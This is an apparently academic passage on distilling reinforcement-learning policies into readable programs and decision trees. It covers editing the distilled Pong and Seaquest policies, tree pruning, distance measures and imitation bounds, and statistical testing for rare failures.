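    if Ball.x <= -0.61:                  RIGHT
    elif Player.y - Ball.y <= -0.81:     LEFT
    else:                                NOOP
else:
    if Ball.x <= 0.05:
        if Enemy.y <= 0.25:              LEFT
        else:                            RIGHT
    elif Ball.x - Ball.y > -0.20 and Player.y - Ball.y > -0.43:  RIGHT
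    else:                                NOOP
```

RIGHT moves the paddle up, LEFT moves it down, and NOOP leaves it where it is. One of the six conditions uses the opponent's height, `Enemy.y`, which Kohler and colleagues replaced with `Ball.y`. The edited program played the normal game as well as before and no longer got worse against the lazy opponent.

A reader can spot the suspicious variable in seconds but needs longer to understand its role. When the ball is on the far side, the program moves down if the opponent is high and up if the opponent is low. This is the opposite of following the opponent, and nothing in the program explains why. The condition that subtracts the ball's vertical position from its horizontal position is no clearer. A person can therefore edit the program successfully without fully understanding it.

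Seaquest shows a different kind of fault. The game's manual tells players to rescue divers, but the game rewards shooting enemies and gives nothing for bringing a diver to the surface. The network and the program distilled from it both neglected the divers. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of the program:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

The share of games in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. The network had learned the behavior it was rewarded for, but the reward was wrong. Anyone watching it play could have noticed this without a program, but they would then have had to change the reward and retrain the network to fix it.

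The third edit improved performance at Tennis, where the player changes sides and no single program of up to 64 nodes could match the teacher. Kohler and colleagues distilled one 32-node program for each side and wrote a condition that switches between them. The pair did better than a single 64-node program.

### Whether the teacher has the same fault

All these edits change the student but not the teacher network. If the teacher is to stay in control, perhaps behind a shield, a fault in the student matters only if it is evidence of a fault in the teacher.

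A fault in a distilled policy may not exist in its teacher. The toy Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues missed a ball that its teacher would have hit, so distillation had created that fault. The risk of blaming the wrong policy is greatest when two features nearly always move together. In normal Pong, a student that uses the opponent's paddle and one that uses the ball choose the same action almost everywhere, so both match the teacher about equally well. CART may pick either feature, regardless of which one the teacher uses. INTERPRETER's edit exchanged one feature for the other without changing play in the normal game. A student that uses only the ball therefore doesn't show that its teacher ignores the opponent's paddle.

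One INTERPRETER experiment allows a direct comparison, because its teacher was a rule written by people. The rule for fertilising maize applies 27, 35 and 54 units of nitrogen after 39, 45 and 80 days. The distilled program reproduced its actions with 100% accuracy, yet its first line is:

```
if nitrogen - days_planting < -17.50:
```

The human rule involves no subtraction, but if `nitrogen` is the total applied so far, the difference is −18 on both day 45 (27 − 45) and day 80 (62 − 80), so CART could use one cut-off for both dates. Someone who read only the program might conclude that maize needs fertiliser whenever the nitrogen total falls 17.5 behind the number of days, which is a coincidence of these particular numbers. Kohler and colleagues present the program as an interpretation of the human rule, and an agricultural expert confirmed that the features it uses make sense, but the original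 three dates are a much better explanation.

A fault found by reading the distilled policy is therefore a hypothesis about the teacher. Testing it requires changing the environment so that the two explanations predict different actions, then running the teacher. Delfosse and colleagues did this with the altered opponents, so the Pong result holds for networks as well as trees. Reading the policy still helped them choose which of the many possible changes to try.

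### Pruning large trees

The programs above are short because INTERPRETER limits their size from the start. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distil a large tree with INTERPRETER's method, allowing up to 1,024 leaves, and then cut it down. They compare three procedures:

- Limit the depth, and replace everything below the limit with the most common action there.
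- Turn a node into a leaf if nearly all the training states that reach it call for the same action.
- Run the policy, count how often it visits each node, and remove the least visited nodes as long as the return stays high enough.

After each cut, they merge neighbouring leaves that hold the same action, which changes nothing in the policy's behaviour.

The procedure based on visits did best on most tasks. It removes nodes in batches and measures the return again. If the return has fallen too far, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, so that one important node doesn't protect all the others. The lowest return it accepts is

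```
min( max( last return - D, floor ), original return - D )
```

where D is the largest loss allowed in one step. Suppose the original tree earns 200, D is 10 and the floor is 160. A tree that now earns 180 may drop to 170, but one that earns 165 may drop only to 160. The outer minimum keeps the bar at 190 or below when a pruned tree happens to score better than the original. The published pseudocode does not match this formula. It takes the lower of the floor and the step limit, which would let the return keep sliding below the floor.

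Distillation had already reduced return before any pruning. On the half-cheetah, the tree with up to 1,024 leaves had a return of 5,023, compared with 8,898 for its teacher. On the two-legged walker, the returns were 1,815 and 3,917. Trees for the simpler tasks mostly had returns close to their teachers'.

The most detailed results are for lunar lander with continuous actions:

| Leaves | Return | Share of teacher's return |
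|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 | 90% |
| 654 | 219 | 83% |
| 116 | 138 | 52% |
| 32 | 206 | 78% |
| 29 | 185 | 70% |

With 32 leaves, the tree's return is 13% lower than with 1,024 but still above 200, the usual threshold for solving the task. It also does much better than the 116-leaf tree it was pruned from. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning can remove branches that fit the training data too closely. Chance may also contribute, because the reported spread is at least 91 points at every size, and picking the best of many noisy results overstates its performance.

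On cart-pole, the last step reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without lowering its return. VIPER had found a two-leaf tree that earned the maximum return on the older, shorter version of the task, so shrinking a large tree does not necessarily produce the smallest one that performs well.

Visit counts are a risky guide to pruning when safety matters. A policy that balances a pole well rarely lets it reach 11 degrees, so the branch that handles this state is among the first candidates for removal. Ringer and Tokic know that rarely visited nodes can be crucial, so they check the return. But a branch that prevents one crash in ten thousand episodes has almost no effect on average return. An engineer who prunes a tree after proving it safe would have to repeat the proof.

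The procedure records each accepted cut and its effect on return, so a person can later check which branches were removed. Whether people understand the smaller trees better is untested. Ringer and Tokic measure readability by the number of leaves, and acknowledge that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to read than a smaller one.

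## How the choice of distance changes which policy is selected

An exact copy of the network would have distance zero by every measure, so the choice of distance matters mainly when the policy class is too small to contain one. Every policy in such a class makes errors somewhere, and the distance determines where the selected policy makes them.

### Three programs for one road

Take a made-up car that meets only three situations. Its network steers 0 on open road, 0.5 on a bend and 1.0, a full turn, at the edge of a cliff. The policy class contains three programs:

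| Situation | Share of the network's time | Network | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Bend | 9% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Cliff edge | 1% | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each time A fails to turn at the edge, it loses a return of 100. B loses 2 per visit to the bend, where the road is narrow. The other differences cost nothing, because the open road leaves room to wander. These losses are V − Q, the quantity behind VIPER's weights. Averaged over the network's states, the four distances are:

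| Distance | A | B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of disagreements | 0.01 | 0.90 + 0.09 = 0.99 | 0.90 | A |
| Mean squared difference | 0.01 × 1² = 0.01 | 0.99 × 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.90 × 0.2² = 0.036 | B |
| Largest difference | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | B |
| Lost return | 0.01 × 100 = 1.0 | 0.09 × 2 = 0.18 | 0 | C |

The share of disagreements selects the program that ignores the cliff, because it counts B's error of 0.05 on the open road as a full mistake. This makes little sense for continuous actions. If only differences above 0.1 count as disagreements, the shares are 0.01 for A, 0 for B and 0.90 for C, so the measure selects B.

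Squaring the differences also affects which policy is selected. The mean unsquared difference is 0.01 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.18 for C, which selects A again. NDPS adds up unsquared differences, while Zhu and colleagues square them in their shield synthesis, so on these states the two methods would select different programs as the nearest (ignoring the shield synthesis penalty for unsafe states).

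### The same programs on their own states

A never turns away from the cliff, so suppose it spends 10% of its time at the edge when it drives. B and C turn as the network does, and their state distributions stay the same. A's scores become:

```
share of disagreements:    0.10 × 1    = 0.10
mean squared difference:   0.10 × 1²   = 0.10
largest difference:        1.0         (unchanged)
lost return:               0.10 × 100  = 10
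```

By mean squared difference, A is now the worst of the three instead of the second best. But choosing the policy with the lowest share of disagreements still selects A, since 0.10 is far below 0.90. Running the student, as DAgger does, corrects how often each mistake is counted, but the choice of distance still determines how much weight each mistake gets.

The lost return of 1.0 in the first table was also too low by a factor of ten. The identity that Bastani and colleagues prove combines the network's values with the student's states, whereas the table used the network's states. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* uses a mirrored version, which keeps the network's states but takes the values from the student. Both give the same gap per step:

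```
A's states, network's values:    0.10 × 100   = 10
network's states, A's values:    0.01 × 1,000 = 10
```

The 1,000 is what A would gain by copying the network's turn once at the edge and then driving on as usual. It exceeds 100 because failing to turn leads to more visits to the edge. With the mirrored version, the student doesn't have to drive again to determine which states count, but every candidate program needs a new value function.

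### Policies that choose at random

Many networks output a probability for each action, and the usual distance for them is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the network's probabilities to the student's, averaged over the states the network visits. This distance is infinite if the student gives zero probability to an action the network sometimes takes, as a deterministic program does. To avoid this, the program can output probabilities too, or it can imitate only the network's most likely action. The second option changes the teacher, because always taking the most likely action can earn more or less reward than sampling from the network's probabilities.

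KL divergence also doesn't measure how much a mistake reduces the return. Suppose the network chooses each of two equally good lanes with probability 0.5 on the open road, and turns with probability 0.99 at the edge. Program D matches the network except at the edge, where it turns with probability 0.5. Program E differs from the network only on the open road, where it chooses the lanes with probabilities 0.57 and 0.43.

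```
D:  0.01 × [ 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5) ]  = 0.0064
E:  0.90 × [ 0.5 log(0.5/0.57) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.43) ]    = 0.0089
```

The smaller divergence belongs to D, which tosses a coin at the cliff.

#### The bound on lost return

A small enough KL divergence does limit the loss. Let ε be the average divergence and let every reward lie between −R and R. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, prove that

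```
return of network - return of student  ≤  2√2 × R × √ε / (1 - γ)²
```

A version with half that constant follows in four steps:

1. In each state, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, is at most √(KL/2). This is Pinsker's inequality.
2. The average of this distance over the network's states is at most √(ε/2), because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.
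3. Choosing a different action costs at most 2R/(1 − γ), the whole range of possible returns.
4. Differences can arise throughout the run, whose effective length is 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying the three factors gives √2 × R × √ε / (1 − γ)².

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) uses the first two steps to limit how far a policy moves during training. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an equivalent of the final result for rewards that start at zero.

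With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the sharper version of the bound is 14 at γ = 0.9, where the returns of two policies can differ by at most 20. At γ = 0.99 it is 1,414, although the returns can differ by at most 200. The bound is informative at γ = 0.99 only if ε is below 0.0002, which allows a student to choose between two actions with probabilities of about 51% and 49% where the network gives each 50%, but not much more.

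The bound is loose mainly because the last two steps count every difference as if it lost the largest possible return. E's preference for one lane doesn't reduce the return, but it is counted as heavily as a missed turn. Still, no formula that uses only ε, R and γ can avoid the quadratic growth. Xu and colleagues give an example with three states, two of which the agent can never leave, where a wrong choice affects all later rewards.

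On ordinary tasks, students often lose less return than worst-case bounds allow. Foster and colleagues trained neural students to imitate experts on a simulated walker and the Atari game Beam Rider, with episodes of different lengths. The share of return that the students lost did not grow with episode length. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) derives a similarly loose bound for training. The bound multiplies the largest KL divergence by 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage, a factor of about 40,000 at γ = 0.99 if that advantage is 1. Training steps based on this bound would be very small, so the method caps the average divergence at a chosen value instead.

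#### Replacing the worst case with actual costs

For deterministic policies, *From Black Box to Executable Logic* proves a similar bound of 2Rε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the share of the teacher's states on which the two policies disagree. At γ = 0.99, Program A's share of 0.01 gives 200R, which equals the largest possible difference in return between two policies. The paper then replaces the worst-case loss of return in each state with the actual loss. On a key-and-locked-door task with 16,944 reachable states, this tightened the bound by a median factor of about 13,700, and the bound was informative in all fifteen training runs.

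The calculation requires solving a system of equations over all states, so it suits only small tasks with a complete model. The same equations give both returns exactly, so the gap between them is already known. The refined bound is therefore more useful for showing which disagreements cause the gap than for bounding its size.

### A distance for each purpose

#### Explaining the network

Lost return is the wrong distance for choosing an explanation, because an explanation should describe what the network does even where acting differently would not lower the return. C loses no return, but a reader would wrongly conclude from it that the network swerves on open road. From A, a reader would wrongly conclude that the network ignores cliffs. B closely describes what the network does in all three situations, and either the mean squared difference or a count with a tolerance selects it.

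As with the paddle and the ball in Pong, agreement on actions doesn't show that the student and the network use the same information. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) distilled a network that relieves overloaded power lines by switching connections on a simulated 14-substation grid. The 100-leaf tree chose the network's preferred action, out of 219, in 78.3% of test states. But the tree relied mainly on the grid's current connections, while the network relied mainly on how heavily each line was loaded. An engineer who used the tree to explain the network's choices would therefore learn the wrong reasons for many of the actions the tree predicted correctly.

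#### Replacing the network

Here lost return on the student's own states is the right distance, and it selects C. The grid study shows how little agreement may matter. A forest of 100 trees agreed with the network in only 63.3% of states, 15 points less than the single tree, but the two had almost the same average reward over 100 test episodes:

| Policy | Agreement with network | Average reward | Episodes that lasted three weeks |
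|---|---|---|---|
| Network | – | 4,529.9 | 37 |
| Tree | 78.3% | 5,584.0 | 59 |
| Forest | 63.3% | 5,580.6 | 59 |

Both students outperformed their teacher. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that this is partly because the students always choose the same action in a given state, while the network sometimes picks a worse one at random. Comparing the students with a version of the network that always takes its most likely action would test this. Reward is also an incomplete measure of a policy. In one scenario, the tree completed the full three weeks but briefly pushed a line more than 20% above its thermal limit.

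#### Guarding the network

A backup program must first be safe, which rules out A. The next criterion is the intervention rate, and C's error of 0.2 on the open road might not cause any interventions. The choice between B and C therefore depends on the safe region, which none of the four distances takes into account.

#### Proving something about the network

A proof about the program extends to the network only if the largest difference between the two is limited, so B is the natural choice if the proof tolerates a steering error of 0.05 everywhere. But a single limit for the whole road can be stricter than necessary in some places. If each situation has its own limit, C also works as long as the proof tolerates an error of 0.2 on the open road, where there is room. C needs no tolerance on the bend or at the edge.

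### Errors in the learned Q-function

The lost return in the example is exact, whereas VIPER has to take it from a network's estimates. Suppose a critic has rarely seen the cliff and puts A's loss there at 10 instead of 100. Suppose it also charges C 0.5 per visit to the open road, where the true loss is zero. On the network's states, the scores become:

```
A:  0.01 × 10  = 0.10
B:  0.09 × 2   = 0.18
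C:  0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45
```

The cost-weighted distance now selects A. The car spends 90 times as long on the open road as at the edge, so the error of 0.5 on the open road has as much effect as an error of 45 at the edge would.

If the critic overestimates every action in a state by 50, the error cancels in V − Q and does no harm. The critic only needs to estimate the differences between action values correctly, but a good teacher provides little evidence about these differences because it seldom takes bad actions.

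VIPER's weights are especially sensitive to errors in the critic because they use the lowest Q in each state. Suppose that all 219 actions in the grid task were equally good in some state, and that the critic's errors were independent with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the 219 estimates would then be about 2.8 too low on average, and VIPER would give the state a substantial weight even though the choice of action there doesn't matter.

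In the grid study, the network's value estimates explained only about 15% of the variation in returns, so weights based on them would have been unreliable. Dmitruka and Freivalds instead trained the students only on states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. This is a crude way to focus on decisions where mistakes do more harm, but it doesn't need a critic.

With a simulator, one can check the critic directly. Schulman and colleagues describe a suitable procedure, which they use for training. It restores the simulator to a saved state, tries several actions, and lets the policy continue after each. Using the same random numbers for every action makes the estimated differences between actions much more precise. It makes sense to check some low-weight states too, because states whose danger the critic underestimates would be among them. VIPER also reduces the effect of critic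 errors by choosing its final tree on validation runs, but this helps only if some round has produced a good tree.

### Measuring the error that remains

#### Disagreement on new states

The simplest test compares the student with the network on states that the search did not use. It should hold out whole episodes, because neighbouring states within an episode are often nearly identical. It should also measure disagreement separately on the states the network visits and the states the student visits. Program A disagrees with the network in 1% of the network's states and 10% of its own, which suggests that its mistakes lead to more mistakes. Neither rate shows that the mistakes happen at a cliff, because both count only how often the two policies disagree.

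Correlation between the two policies' actions can miss even more. A program that steers half as much as the network correlates perfectly with it, but turns only half as sharply at the edge. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) sensibly reports correlation together with the mean squared difference, the return over 50 episodes, and the share of episodes in which its tree policy keeps its balance for 1,000 steps.

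High agreement also proves little about rare events. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled networks that control five to seven simulated drones into decision trees, which matched the networks on 97.9% of 20,000 held-out decisions. At that rate, a drone's tree and network would differ about four times in a 200-step flight. The verified model had a collision probability of 0.3%, below the permitted 1%. But the trees and networks disagreed on 2.1% of decisions, seven times that probability, so the agreement rate alone could not show that the networks are equally safe.

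Farooq and Iqbal therefore also ran the original networks. Across the properties they checked, the results differed from the model's by less than 0.6 percentage points. For seven drones, the model's upper estimate of the collision probability was 0.41%, and the networks collided in 0.38% of runs. This is good evidence that the result carries over to the networks in the tested conditions, but it isn't a proof because it comes from sampled runs.

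#### Paired runs

To estimate the distillation gap, one can run student and network from the same starting states with the same random numbers, and average the differences in return. Suppose each policy's return has a standard deviation of 20 and the paired returns have a correlation of 0.9. Over 100 runs per policy,

```
separate runs:   sd of difference = √(20² + 20²)                  = 28.3
                 95% interval     = average ± 5.5

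paired runs:     sd of difference = √(20² + 20² - 2×0.9×20×20)    = 8.9
                 95% interval     = average ± 1.8
```

Separate runs would need ten times as many episodes for the same precision. The benefit shrinks if the policies' different actions soon lead to unrelated situations.

Such an interval applies only to the two policies tested. Testing whether the method works reliably requires several training runs. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, the improved program beat its teacher by an average of 0.100 over fifteen training runs in which the teacher's training was cut short, with a 95% interval from 0.096 to 0.104. The returns were exact, so this interval reflects differences between training runs.

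#### Success rates

Many tasks give only success or failure, so a few test runs reveal very little about a policy's success rate. For ten successes in ten runs, the textbook confidence interval is 100% plus or minus zero. The Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for robot policies, gives a more realistic range of 72% to 100%. Near a success rate of 50%, *RoboLab* (2026) puts the uncertainty at about ±30 percentage points with 10 runs and ±10 with 100.

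Comparing two policies is even harder. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a case with 20 runs per policy and an 18-point difference, where the policy that scored lower still has a more than 10% chance of being better. According to *Physical AI* (2026), reliably distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent runs per policy.

Testing can stop earlier if the statistical method allows for repeated looks at the data. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes such a method, which needed up to 70% fewer runs than a fixed-size test. The method distinguished policies faster when it scored partial progress instead of success alone. Stopping an ordinary test as soon as the student looks good would make the reported confidence too high.

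#### Rare failures

If a policy fails with probability p per run, the chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 independent runs is (1 − p)^1000. This chance is about 5% at p = 0.003, so Aegis's 1,000 safe runs imply a failure rate below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. For 50 safe runs, the limit is about 6%. The steps of a single long run do not count as independent runs, and the calculation does not cover conditions that the test left out.

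Suppose a student goes over a cliff in one run out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 runs would miss this about 90% of the time. If each failure lowers a run's return by 100, the average return drops by only 0.01, which is far too little for the paired comparison above to detect.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that fell once in about 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more than the agent's whole training. They instead trained a predictor on failures from earlier, weaker versions of the agent and tested the starting positions it rated most dangerous. The median search found a fall after 33 episodes. For a racing car in TORCS, the method found a crash in 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

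Searching for failures makes them look more common than they are. To estimate the true rate, Uesato and colleagues weight each result to correct for how often the search chose that starting position. If the search chose a position 50 times as often as it normally occurs, a failure there counts as one fiftieth of a failure. For the humanoid, 15,000 episodes were enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of three at 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

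In distillation, the discarded students from early DAgger rounds might serve as the weaker versions. The network's failures would be less useful because distillation can introduce faults that the network lacks. The method also depends on weak and strong versions failing in related ways. If the final student has a new kind of fault, the predictor may direct the search away from it.
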